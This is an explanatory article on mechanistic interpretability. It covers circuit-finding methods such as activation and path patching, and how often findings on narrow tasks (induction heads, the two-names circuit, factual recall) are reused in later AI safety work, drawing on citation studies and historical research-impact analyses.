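# How often interpretability findings on narrow tasks are reused in later AI safety work

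## Circuit findings and the experiments behind them

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by working out the computation inside it. Since about 2021, researchers have explained how language models, the networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, do a number of small, sharply defined tasks, such as repeating a pattern from earlier in a text or naming the city where a landmark stands. Many of them justified the work as groundwork for AI safety, arguing that people who understand the parts of a model should be better able to prevent, detect or reduce harmful behaviour in it. It can be hard to tell whether later safety work has drawn on these findings, because a safety team can borrow an experimental technique from an interpretability paper without relying on any of the paper's findings. Distinguishing the reuse of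 a technique from the reuse of a finding requires knowing what the experiments involve.

### Inside a transformer

Almost all modern language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It converts each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model used throughout this literature, has 12 layers, while GPT-3 has 96. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that govern the calculation in each layer. Activations are the values the model computes while processing a particular text. Circuit experiments consist mostly of reading or replacing activations.

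Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out a picture of this process that later circuit papers took over. At each token position the model keeps a running total, the residual stream. Every layer takes its input from the running total and adds its output back in:

new total = old total + attention output + MLP output

Apart from a rescaling step, the model changes the stream only by adding to it. The stream at any depth is therefore the original token vector plus the outputs of all earlier components, so a researcher can study what any one component contributed.

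Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head assigns weights to that position and the earlier ones, mixes their vectors accordingly, transforms the mixture and adds the result to the stream. One set of matrices determines where the head copies from and another determines what it copies, so researchers can study the two separately. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads, 12 in each layer. Multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers work on one position at a time. They expand the vector into a larger set of neurons, apply a nonlinear function and add the result to the stream. MLP layers have proved harder to interpret, and Elhage and colleagues left them out of most of their analysis because they had had much less success in understanding them.

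After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary. Exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials gives probabilities. The difference between two tokens' logits is therefore the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so a token whose logit is 4 higher than another's is about 55 times as probable.

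### Circuits and narrow tasks

A circuit is a small set of model components, with the connections between them, that carries out a particular behaviour. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) treated the model as a graph, with attention heads and other components as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges, and defined a circuit as the part of the graph responsible for the behaviour. To test a proposed circuit, researchers switch off everything outside it and check whether the behaviour survives, as it should. Passing this test doesn't show that the circuit is the smallest set that would pass, and researchers usually don't claim that it is.

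The behaviour is nearly always a narrow task, meaning a tightly specified problem with templated prompts and usually a one-token answer. Wang and colleagues used unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". They generated the sentences from 15 templates with random single-token names. A task like this has one right answer and an obvious wrong one, so researchers can measure performance with a single number, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 examples, GPT-2 Small averaged a difference of 3.56, or odds of roughly 35 to 1, and favoured the right name 99.3% of the time. The average probability of the right name was only 49%, since other words could also come next. The logit difference excludes the effect of those other words because it compares only the two names.

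Narrow tasks also let researchers build pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, and different pairs isolate different parts of the model's computation. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of "The Colosseum is in". Researchers can change only the landmark by replacing the Colosseum with the Louvre, or change the language while keeping the landmark by translating the sentence into Italian.

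Researchers turned to small models with public weights for practical reasons. Their experiments require reading and overwriting activations, which companies that sell access to large models rarely allow. They also require many runs. Testing every head of GPT-2 Small at every position of a 15-token sentence takes 2,160 runs for a single pair of prompts.

In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) use the term "streetlight interpretability" for the habit of choosing tasks because they are simple to define and study, which they say gives a misleading impression of how hard it would be to explain an arbitrary task. Strictly speaking, a result about a narrow task is also only a result about the prompts used to study it. In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) define a behaviour by the dataset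 that exhibits it, and warn that an explanation that is accurate on one dataset will not in general hold on another.

### Ablation, activation patching and path patching

In this invented example, a small model completes "The dogs in the yard" with "are" and "The dog in the yard" with "is". To do this, it must carry information about whether the noun is singular or plural from the second word to the last position, where it makes its prediction. A researcher suspects that an attention head in a middle layer, labeled head A, does this.

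The oldest test is ablation, which removes a component's contribution to see what changes. The researcher runs the model on "The dogs in the yard", sets head A's output to zero and finds that the logit difference between "are" and "is" falls from +4 to +1. Head A evidently matters, but the test doesn't show what information its output carried. It might have been whether the noun was singular or plural, or only that the subject is an animal. Zero is also an arbitrary value, and later components may depend on the head's usual output as a kind of constant. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy in practice and switched to mean ablation, which replaces the component's output with its average over a reference set of prompts. Averaging over both singular and plural sentences would remove the information about the noun's number and keep whatever the sentences share.

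Activation patching, a more selective method, copies an internal value from one run of the model into another to test whether that value causes the output. *PatchLens* (2026), a paper on adapting such techniques for non-experts, reduces the procedure to two prompts and three runs. In the clean run, the researcher gives the model the plural sentence and saves its activations. In the corrupted run, the researcher gives it the singular sentence to get a baseline. In the patched run, the researcher uses the singular sentence again but replaces head A's output at the last position with the value saved from the clean run, and the later layers compute from that value.

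| Run | Prompt | Head A's output | Logit of "are" | Logit of "is" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | The dogs in the yard | its own | 9 | 5 | +4 |
| Corrupted | The dog in the yard | its own | 5 | 8 | −3 |
| Patched | The dog in the yard | from the clean run | 8 | 6 | +2 |

The patch moves the difference from −3 to +2, which is 5 of the 7 points that separate the corrupted run from the clean one. The prompts differ only in whether the noun is singular or plural, so head A must be passing on that information. The researcher then repeats the patch for every other head and layer to see which have a comparable effect.

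Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference to other measures because components add to the residual stream, and their effects on the logits add up in roughly the same way. Effects on probabilities don't. A component that raises a logit by 2 might raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. However, the logit difference can be misleading when a patch simply breaks the model. This can bring the logits of the two words closer together, and a change in the difference from −3 to 0 looks like progress. Checking each logit separately guards against this mistake. In the example, the logit of "are" itself rises from 5 to 8.

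The result of patching also depends on its direction. Denoising copies clean values into a corrupted run and tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising copies corrupted values into a clean run and tests whether the component is necessary to maintain it. If heads A and B do the same job in parallel, noising A alone changes little because B still supplies the right value, so A looks unimportant. Such redundancy occurs in real models; Heimersheim and Nanda cite work in which other components made up about 70% of what a disabled one had contributed. If the model instead needs both heads at once, denoising either alone does not restore the behaviour, but noising either one disrupts it.

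Another way to corrupt a prompt is to add random noise to it. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) added noise to the vectors for the subject of a sentence, such as "The Space Needle", and then restored single activations to see which ones brought back the right answer. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared metrics and corruption methods on models of up to 6 billion parameters and found that changing them could change the interpretation. A claim that a component performs some function therefore depends on the prompts, corruption method and metric used to test it, and anyone who reuses the claim also relies on those choices.

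An ordinary patch to head A affects every later component. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, can limit the patch to one of them. For example, a researcher can send head A's clean value to one MLP layer while everything else receives the corrupted value. If the difference then rises from −3 to +1.5, but rises only to −2.5 when the clean value goes straight to the output, most of head A's influence runs through that MLP layer. Wang and colleagues used path patching in the noising direction and worked backwards from the logits. They looked for the heads that acted directly on the logits, then for the heads that acted on those, until they had a circuit.

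Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues turned the technique into a general test. A researcher lists the paths through the network that supposedly matter, feeds a different input through all the others, and measures how far the output moves:

proportion explained = 1 − (average change with the unlisted paths replaced ÷ average change with every path replaced)

A perfect account scores 100%, and one no better than claiming that nothing matters scores 0%. Because the score is an average, an account can score high and still be badly wrong on a few inputs. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest looking at the worst case instead when rare failures matter, as they surely do in safety.

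All of this achieves localization, meaning that it identifies the components responsible for a behaviour. Working out what those components compute is a separate stage. Sharkey and colleagues describe it as much less formulaic, with researchers guessing at a function, testing the guess by experiment and repeating the process until they are satisfied.

### Probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders

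Safety researchers also use tools that do not require a known circuit, such as probes. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property, such as whether a statement is true, from a model's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour, such as making it refuse more or fewer requests. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that a direction that controls refusal may not capture everything about how the model represents refusal.

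A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained to split activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. It needs no labelled examples, and researchers have used SAEs to extract millions of features from large models.

### From image models to language models

The study of circuits began with image models. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, March 2020) proposed treating single neurons and the connections between them as worth serious study. It focused on InceptionV1, an image classifier with around 10,000 neurons. The online journal Distill invited a series of short papers that would examine the model neuron by neuron. The circuits in these papers were finer-grained than the later ones in language models. Their nodes were features, often individual neurons, and researchers worked out the algorithm from the weights between them. For example, one neuron detected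 cars by combining wheels at the bottom of its receptive field with windows at the top.

Olah and colleagues also speculated that similar features and circuits form in different models and on different tasks, a claim they called universality. They admitted that their evidence was anecdotal, mainly that curve detectors and a few other simple features kept appearing in the image models they examined. The claim matters a great deal to anyone hoping to reuse a finding. If universality is mostly false, they wrote, researchers would have to concentrate on a handful of socially important models and "hope they stop changing every year".

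Elhage and colleagues, at Anthropic, extended the programme to transformers in December 2021, starting with models of at most two layers. They found induction heads, which continue a pattern that occurred earlier in the text. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied these heads in larger models in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. Meanwhile, Meng and colleagues studied factual recall, looking for the parts of GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, that supply "Seattle" after "The Space Needle is in downtown". In November 2022, Wang and colleagues published their circuit for choosing between two names, a task they called indirect object identification. Researchers published circuits for other small tasks in 2023, including one for comparing numbers. Induction heads, the indirect object identification circuit and factual recall make good test cases because the work on all three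 was published at least four years ago, so safety researchers have had time to use it.

These researchers acknowledged that their work was far from a full account of a large model, but they hoped it would lead further. Olah and colleagues thought that, with enough effort, statements about a model's behaviour might be broken down into statements about its circuits, which could then serve as a foundation for the whole field. Elhage and colleagues hoped that reverse engineering would help explain present safety problems and perhaps anticipate those of future models. Olsson and colleagues named frontier models, with hundreds of layers, as the eventual target. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had a more modest hope, that even a substantially incomplete account might help find inputs that make a model fail. These hopes share the expectation that well-understood parts will add up to an understanding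 useful for safety. In a 2026 survey of the field, Barez and colleagues observed that many studies assume this and that the assumption remains largely untested.

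## What counts as reuse, and what citation data show

One way to test whether narrow results are collectively useful for safety is to look at how later safety researchers used them. Citations give some evidence of this, but researchers cite earlier work for many reasons. A paper on removing dangerous knowledge from a model may cite a dozen interpretability papers and rely on only two or three. Any figure for how often people reuse narrow findings therefore depends on what counts as reuse, and on whether the count starts from the findings or from the safety tools.

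### Four kinds of reuse

The hopes of Olah, Elhage and their colleagues rested mainly on the reuse of findings, in which later researchers act on a component or mechanism because an earlier study established what it does. For example, a safety team might switch off a model's induction heads to stop it from continuing a harmful pattern, because Olsson and colleagues showed that those heads continue patterns. The team is relying on that finding, and if it is wrong, they have switched off the wrong heads.

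In method reuse, later researchers apply an experimental technique from an earlier study to a different behaviour. For example, a team that uses path patching to study how a model refuses requests takes the technique from Wang and colleagues. The team's work would not be affected if Wang and colleagues' account of how GPT-2 Small chooses between two names were wrong.

Test-case reuse means using an earlier circuit, task or dataset to check or compare methods. For example, a researcher can test a new algorithm for finding circuits automatically by checking whether it recovers the heads that Wang and colleagues found by hand in the two-names task. An error in the original circuit would matter because the algorithm would be judged against a wrong answer, but nobody is using the circuit to make a model safer.

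Finally, a background citation gives context or vocabulary, and the later work does not depend on it. A paper might cite Elhage and colleagues only to explain the term "residual stream".

These distinctions affect what a high rate of reuse would mean. If safety researchers mostly reuse methods, then narrow tasks were useful for developing techniques, and many other well-behaved tasks would have worked as well. The choice of topic, such as induction heads or factual recall, matters if they reuse the findings themselves.

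### The citations in one unlearning paper

Real papers mix the four kinds. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) tried to make language models forget or change harmless facts, such as which sport an athlete plays. Unlearning means altering a trained model so that it loses knowledge or an ability, and safety researchers would like to use it to remove dangerous knowledge. Guo and colleagues allowed training to change only a chosen set of components, and compared several ways of choosing them.

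Guo and colleagues based their preferred choice of layers to edit on two 2023 studies of factual recall, by Geva and colleagues and by Nanda and colleagues. According to these studies, a model recalls a fact in stages. Certain MLP layers first look up information about the subject and add it to the vector at the subject's position. Later components then extract the attribute the prompt asks for and move it to the last position. Guo and colleagues reasoned that editing the extraction stage would leave the knowledge inside the model, where a differently worded prompt might still bring it out, so they edited only the lookup layers. This is finding reuse because they would have had no reason to pick those layers without the earlier account of the stages.

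Nanda and colleagues had studied Pythia 2.8B. Guo and colleagues used three larger models, Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, so they could not simply copy the layer numbers. To find the lookup layers in each model, they trained probes to predict an athlete's sport from the activations at different depths and chose the layers where the probes' accuracy rose rapidly. They reused the description of a mechanism but had to find its components again. Much reuse of findings would have to take this form, because developers replace their models so often.

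The probes worked because the athletes played only three sports, which left only three possible answers. They would not work on CounterFact, a dataset of varied facts that Meng and colleagues assembled. For that dataset, Guo and colleagues used path patching, citing Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. Guo's team first looked for components that directly affected the difference between the logits of a right and a wrong answer, and treated these as the extraction stage. They then patched the paths from MLP layers into that stage to see which layers contributed most through it. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues supplied the technique but no information about how models store facts.

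Guo and colleagues used CounterFact, from the work of Meng and colleagues, as a test case. They also used causal tracing, the noise-and-restore procedure from the same work, as a rival way of choosing components, and compared its results with their own. From Nanda and colleagues they took a finding and a dataset covering 1,567 athletes. They cited Olah and colleagues once, for the idea that a model contains circuits, and took some notation from Elhage and colleagues.

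| Earlier work | What Guo and colleagues took from it | Kind of reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Geva and colleagues (2023) | The account of a lookup stage and an extraction stage | Finding |
| Nanda and colleagues (2023) | The same account, and the athletes dataset | Finding and test case |
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | Path patching | Method |
| Meng and colleagues | CounterFact, and causal tracing as a rival to compare against | Test case |
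| Olah and colleagues | The idea of a circuit | Background |
| Elhage and colleagues | Notation for a model's components | Background |

One more citation doesn't fit neatly into any of the four kinds. Hase and colleagues (2023) questioned whether causal tracing helps people choose where to edit. Guo and colleagues cite this doubt and report that their results confirm it. The doubt is relevant to their case for another approach, but it concerns the value of a technique rather than what any component does. Counting it as reuse of a finding would raise the total, and neither including it nor leaving it out would be obviously wrong.

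### Whether the finding made a difference

Even when later work clearly reuses a finding, the researchers might have done the same thing without that finding and cited the earlier paper because it offered a convenient explanation. The position paper *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, May 2026) defines interpretability work as actionable if it produces insights about a model that inform or guide actions towards goals outside interpretability. It defines these actions as human decisions that "would not have been taken otherwise".

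Researchers usually can't apply this demanding test directly, because they can't observe what a team would have done without the earlier paper. An experiment can come close by including the alternatives. Besides the lookup layers, Guo and colleagues edited randomly selected components, randomly selected MLP layers, all the MLP layers, and the whole model. They kept the number of parameters equal between the lookup layers, the random components and the components that causal tracing picked out. The comparison with random MLP layers is the most informative for judging reuse. If editing those had worked just as well, a rule of thumb such as "edit the MLP layers" would have been enough, and the detailed account of factual recall would have been unnecessary. Edits to the lookup layers held up better against rephrased questions and retraining, so the finding improved the result in these cases,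 though the experiments don't show that any developer has changed how it trains or releases a model.

Orgad and colleagues grade actionability by concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how precisely a paper specifies the action. A remark that a result "could inform safety research" is near the bottom of the scale, and a full specification with implementation details is at the top. Validation is how much evidence there is that the action achieves something outside interpretability, from an untested suggestion to a systematic evaluation. In their checklist for researchers, they also ask whether a method does better than standard alternatives such as prompting and fine-tuning.

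Some influential papers score low on both scales. Orgad and colleagues place Wang and colleagues' circuit there, along with a 2021 paper in which Geva and colleagues described MLP layers as a kind of memory that matches patterns and returns stored information. They regard such exploratory work as necessary, and point out that the memory idea encouraged later research on where models store facts and how to change them. They place the editing methods that grew out of it, including Meng and colleagues' method, high on both scales. A grade based on a paper's own contents can therefore show how much work was left for others, but not whether the findings were useful later.

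The paper also gives one of the few numbers on the subject. Of the papers submitted to a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability at the machine learning conference ICML, 21.8% had at least one reviewer who flagged them as insufficiently actionable. This number measures reviewers' opinions of new papers, which nobody had had time to reuse. The other 78.2% were not necessarily useful, since the absence of a complaint doesn't mean that anybody acted on a paper, and people who submit to a workshop with that title presumably try harder than most to describe an application. On the other hand, one dissatisfied reviewer was enough to put a paper in the 21.8%. Orgad and colleagues write that the successful cases they collected are a relatively small fraction of the literature, but they do not estimate how small.

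### Tracing forwards and tracing backwards

An investigator can trace reuse forwards, by following what later researchers did with a finding, or backwards, by asking what a tool's makers drew on. The two methods can produce very different rates from the same facts. Suppose researchers have published 100 narrow findings and developers use 10 safety tools. Only three of the tools rely on a narrow finding, and it is the same one each time. Tracing forwards to these tools gives a reuse rate of 1% of findings, while tracing backwards shows that 30% of tools rely on one.

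forward rate = findings that a tool relies on ÷ all findings = 1 ÷ 100 = 1%

backward rate = tools that rely on a finding ÷ all tools = 3 ÷ 10 = 30%

Both figures are correct. The forward rate is evidence about whether the next circuit paper is likely to lead to a tool, and the backward rate is evidence about whether today's tools would exist without this kind of research. A backward trace starts from things that worked, so it misses every finding that led nowhere. Quoting only the 30% backward rate could therefore make narrow research look much more worthwhile than it was.

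Science policy researchers met the same difficulties in the 1960s and 1970s, when American officials wanted to know whether basic research produced practical benefits. Their three best-known studies show how much the answer can change with the period covered and the definitions that go with it. They cannot show how much the direction of tracing matters, because all three traced backwards.

The first was a military study, and its final results appear in the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering's *Project Hindsight* (1969). Teams of scientists and engineers examined 20 weapons and other pieces of equipment, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, a howitzer and a transport aircraft. They looked for science or technology that earlier equipment of the same type had lacked. When they found some, they asked the current user where the idea had come from, interviewed that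 source, and repeated the question until they reached the originator. They worked backwards because people who do basic research seldom know all the ways others will eventually use it.

The teams documented 710 events, each a new idea and the work that tested it. In a 1967 summary, Sherwin and Isenson, two of the officials in charge, reported that a recognized defence need had motivated nearly 95% of the events. Only 0.3%, or about two events, came from undirected science, meaning research that was not part of a larger programme run by an agency with a practical mission.

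The 0.3% is low in large part because of how the teams counted, so it doesn't show that undirected science was almost useless to weapons designers. The teams considered only contributions made after 1945 and spent about three months on each system. They estimated that a more thorough search might have found two or three times as many events. A simple tally also gives the work behind the transistor no more weight than an improvement in metal plating. The final report warns against drawing conclusions about the value of all scientific knowledge, and notes that people who knew nothing of wave mechanics could hardly have invented the transistor. Sherwin and Isenson thought that undirected science reached engineers mainly after others had organized it into textbooks, handbooks and university courses. An engineer who used it in that form would have had no particular researcher to name.

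The National Science Foundation's *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science* (1968), known as TRACES, followed five innovations back much further, including the videotape recorder, the electron microscope and the contraceptive pill. All five originated in research without a practical mission, which accounted for about 70% of the events in their histories. Some of those histories began in the nineteenth century. The longer period explains part of the gap between 0.3% and 70%, but the innovations also differed in kind, since the electron microscope depended on a few large discoveries in physics while a missile combines hundreds of modest improvements.

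Definitions mattered more in medicine. Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps, who doubted that lessons from weapons research applied to their field, published a study in 1976 of ten major advances in treating the heart and lungs. With the help of outside experts, they chose 529 key articles behind these advances and classed 62% of them as basic research. *From Bedside to Bench* (Grant, Green and Mason, 2003) examined how they reached this figure. Comroe and Dripps counted research as basic if the investigator tried to determine the mechanism behind an effect, whether or not the work concerned a clinical problem. Under this definition, a doctor who investigated why a drug lowered blood pressure was doing basic research. The Hindsight teams would probably have called the same work directed research, because it served a practical goal.

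Grant and colleagues tried to repeat the study for the intensive care of newborn babies. They asked doctors, nurses and other staff across the United Kingdom to vote for the most important advances, then began to map the research that led to each. They soon found that they had no principled place to stop. One advance was giving steroids to women at risk of premature birth, which helps the baby's lungs mature. Doctors had known about the treatment for some time but adopted it widely only after a statistical analysis combined the results of earlier trials. On a strict reading, the statistical method for combining trials was therefore also essential to the advance, and the same reasoning would make many other things essential too.

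Grant and colleagues also couldn't find a repeatable way to decide which articles were key. Even in the original study, outside reviewers chose an average of 8.4 key articles from each list, while Comroe and Dripps chose 6.7. Grant and colleagues abandoned the original method and started instead with recent papers on five of the advances. They collected the papers these cited, kept the most-cited 5%, and repeated the process until they had four generations of papers. By this measure, between 2% and 21% of the underlying research was basic. They warn against making too much of these figures too, but even the highest is far below the original 62%.

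Anyone counting reuse in AI safety must decide how far back to trace influence. Guo and colleagues relied on the account of factual recall by Geva, Nanda and their colleagues, who may in turn have used the description of the transformer from Elhage and colleagues. Following every such chain to its end would credit nearly all interpretability research to a few early papers. A sensible rule is to go back one step and count a finding only if the people who built the safety intervention acted on it themselves. This rule will miss some real influence, because a developer who trains a probe on the residual stream benefits from the work of Elhage and colleagues but may know the idea only from a tutorial or a software library.

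The choice of period is harder to settle. Research on circuits in language models is only about five years old. In the Hindsight data, even basic research aimed at a specific problem took about nine years to reach a weapon system, and some undirected research took 20 years or more. A low rate of reuse in 2026 may therefore come too early to mean much. But the comparison with weapons research is limited, because the laws of physics applied to the Minuteman missile as much as to anything built before it, while a finding about which heads in GPT-2 Small do a job may not apply to any model still in use in 20 years. Claims about mechanisms, like the one that Guo and colleagues adopted, are more likely to last than claims about particular components.

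### Citations to interpretability research in language processing

In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) measured the influence of interpretability research on natural language processing (NLP). They started with 9,248 papers published from 2018 to 2023 at ACL and EMNLP, two leading NLP conferences. They then added the papers that cited these or were cited by them, which gave a network of 185,384 papers and 786,376 citations. They also surveyed 138 people in the field in spring 2024, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability.

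Mosbach and colleagues studied "interpretability and analysis", a much broader subject than circuits. They defined it as any work that aims at a deeper understanding of how language models and methods behave or work inside. This includes papers on circuits, but also papers on whether models pick up stereotypes. The conferences had accepted 477 such papers. Most of the other papers in the network did not come from either conference, so they trained a classifier to predict each one's subfield from its title and abstract. In two tests on recognizing interpretability and analysis papers, the classifier was right 78.1% and 87.8% of the time.

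To compare subfields, Mosbach and colleagues used the citation success index. For two groups of papers from the same year, it gives the probability that a paper drawn at random from group A has more citations than one drawn at random from group B:

citation success index = P(citations of a random A paper > citations of a random B paper)

An index above 50% favours group A, and one famous paper can't dominate the result. Suppose three papers in group A have 2, 10 and 300 citations and three in group B have 5, 6 and 7. The averages are 104 and 6, which makes group A look 17 times as successful. But the group A paper has more citations in six of the nine possible pairings, so the index is 67%. In the real data for 2023, a random interpretability paper had a 57.1% chance of having more citations than a random paper on machine translation. Only papers on ethics and on large language models did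 better that year.

Most citations of interpretability papers came from outside the subfield, but this was about equally true of other subfields. Interpretability papers also tended to lie on the shortest paths between other papers in the citation network, second only to papers on large language models. Mosbach and colleagues interpret this as a sign that interpretability papers are important to the field as a whole.

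The survey answers were favourable too. All but 5 of the 138 respondents considered the work important, and only 9 said it had no effect on their own work. Most of the effects they reported were on how they thought.

| Effect on the respondent's own work | Works on interpretability | Works on something else |
|---|---|---|
| Provides research ideas | 91% | 60% |
| Changes their picture of what models can and cannot do | 77% | 65% |
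| Helps them explain their results | 64% | 59% |

Respondents generally thought that progress in NLP over the previous five years would have been slower without interpretability findings, but not impossible. Those who worked on interpretability rated its effect on progress lower than outsiders did. Mosbach and colleagues suggest that insiders may judge the average paper, while outsiders have read mainly the well-known ones. Of the five areas covered by the survey, engineering large language models had the weakest result, though it is the closest to what developers do. 31% of respondents thought interpretability work was not important for it, while 72% said the work was very important for research on bias. Among respondents who said what was missing, the most common answer was a bigger picture. One complained of researchers "focusing on interesting individual behaviors", a description that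 fits work on narrow tasks.

This evidence shows that people in NLP read, cite and learn from interpretability papers. To find out what they took from them, Mosbach and colleagues used labels from Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine that automatically classes citations as background, use of a method or comparison of results, and separately marks some as highly influential. Background was the most common reason for citing the leading interpretability papers, followed by use of a method. Use of a method came first for the most-cited papers outside interpretability, many of which introduced popular datasets and models. Orgad and colleagues, a group that includes Mosbach and another member of the 2024 team, later described the influence of interpretability papers as predominantly conceptual. They said that in most citations, researchers do not credit these papers with changes to training,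 architecture or evaluation.

The team then examined 456 papers from outside interpretability that Semantic Scholar had marked as strongly influenced by one of the ten most-cited interpretability papers. More than 33% of these, or at least 150, proposed new methods. Mosbach and colleagues offer them as counterexamples to the claim that interpretability never leads to better models. They do counter that claim, but the 33% is a share of papers already selected for strong influence, not of all papers that cite interpretability research. Some of the examples also don't reuse findings. For instance, some papers propose methods for reducing bias and cite datasets for measuring stereotypes, but researchers who use such a dataset may not need any claim about a model's internal workings. Other examples are closer to reusing findings, such as papers that propose new ways of prompting and cite research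 on how models use the examples in a prompt.

Mosbach and colleagues also examined the 50 most-cited NLP papers outside interpretability. Semantic Scholar had marked 22 of them as strongly influenced by some interpretability paper and 28 as strongly influenced by none. The researchers concluded that the most prominent work in NLP acknowledges interpretability findings but is probably not driven by them. This is compatible with the many new methods they found by tracing forwards from the leading interpretability papers, since interpretability research could have contributed to many modest methods but few of the most widely used ones.

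How much of this applies to AI safety is uncertain. Mosbach and colleagues studied NLP and did not separate out safety research, so none of their percentages is a rate of reuse in safety work. Their starting set omits the machine learning conferences ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML, the online forums LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, and the websites of companies such as Anthropic, where much of the research on circuits appeared. Papers from those places could enter the network only if they cited, or were cited by, an ACL or EMNLP paper. Some came up in the survey, and the influential papers the team discusses include those by Elhage, Meng and Wang and their colleagues. The starting set also ends in 2023, about a year after Wang and colleagues published their circuit, which left little time for anyone to build on it.

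More recent citation totals for the papers on induction heads, the two-names circuit or factual recall would cover the missing years, but they would still combine safety research with everything else. They would also count a paper that mentions circuits in its introduction the same as one whose authors changed a model because of what a circuit does. Semantic Scholar's labels separate background from method, but they have no category for reusing a finding. When Guo and colleagues cite Nanda and colleagues for the lookup stage, an automatic system has to label the citation as background, method or comparison, and none of these labels shows that the choice of layers depended on the cited finding. Someone has to read how Guo and colleagues chose the layers to learn that.

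## Induction heads: the mechanism and its later uses in safety work

Induction heads were more likely to be reused than most narrow findings. Researchers can find them in a new model with a simple test, and they form in models of very different sizes. Olsson and colleagues also linked them to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern or task from its prompt without any change to its weights. In-context learning worries safety researchers because a model can pick up bad patterns this way. Olsson's team warned that it makes a model's behaviour after a long prompt harder to anticipate. The team tested no safety intervention, so any such use had to come from later work.

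### How two heads continue a pattern

Suppose token B follows token A early in a text, and A then appears again. An induction head makes the model more likely to predict B. Elhage and colleagues found in 2021 that this takes two attention heads in different layers:

1. At B's position, a head in an earlier layer attends to the token just before and copies information about it into B's vector. That vector now contains a record that A came before B.
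2. At the second A, the induction head, in a later layer, looks for a position whose record matches the current token. It finds B.
3. The induction head copies B to the current position, which raises B's logit.

Olsson and colleagues showed the effect on the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel. As induction heads formed during training, the model became better at completing "The Dursleys", which occurs several times, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

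*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that the mechanism needs two layers because B and the second A share no information at first. The later head has nothing to match until the earlier head has written its record. The paper reproduced the behaviour in a transformer with two attention layers, one head in each, and no MLP layers.

The rule works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred together in training, so Olsson's team could define induction heads by their behaviour on random tokens. They gave a model a random sequence twice and looked for heads that, on the second pass, attend to the token that came next the first time (prefix matching) and raise that token's logit (copying). The definition doesn't specify how a head does this, and the team saw signs that GPT-2 has a second method that relies on token positions. A behavioural test makes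 the finding easier to reuse because it takes far less work than tracing a circuit by path patching.

### The evidence for a larger role

The main claim of the 2022 paper went well beyond copying. Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might be the mechanism for most in-context learning in large transformers. They studied 34 models and ran more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads. To measure in-context learning, they compared how well a model predicts early and late tokens in a text:

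in-context learning = loss at the 50th token − loss at the 500th token

Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a positive difference means the extra 450 tokens helped. Early in training, the difference was below 0.15. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, it jumped to roughly 0.4 and stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means the typical probability of the right token is about 1.5 times as high at the 500th position as at the 50th. Induction heads formed in the same period. One-layer models, which cannot form induction heads, never developed much in-context learning.

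To test whether induction heads cause in-context learning or only appear at the same time, the team altered the architecture so that a single layer could match on the preceding token. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning too, and two-layer models acquired it earlier. The team also removed heads from trained models. In small models without MLP layers, removing the induction heads eliminated nearly all in-context learning.

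"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports no ablations of attention heads in its larger models, which had up to 13 billion parameters, and it draws on only about 15 snapshots from their training. It therefore grades its evidence as weaker for these models than for the small ones.

| Claim about induction heads | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
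| They account for some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The alternative the researchers took most seriously was that other mechanisms spanning several layers form in the same period and account for much of the in-context learning in large models. But they also found heads in their largest model that passed the nonsense test and did something more abstract. One attended to the matching word in a sentence's translation. Another put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines that followed the same pattern as the current one, such as a month followed by an animal. These examples made it plausible that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models, though a few heads aren't enough to establish it.

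Later researchers could thus take two claims from the paper. The narrow claim, that certain heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it, is about as well established as anything in the field. The broad claim was a hypothesis, and the paper's authors called the evidence for it preliminary and indirect.

### Heads that copy wrong answers

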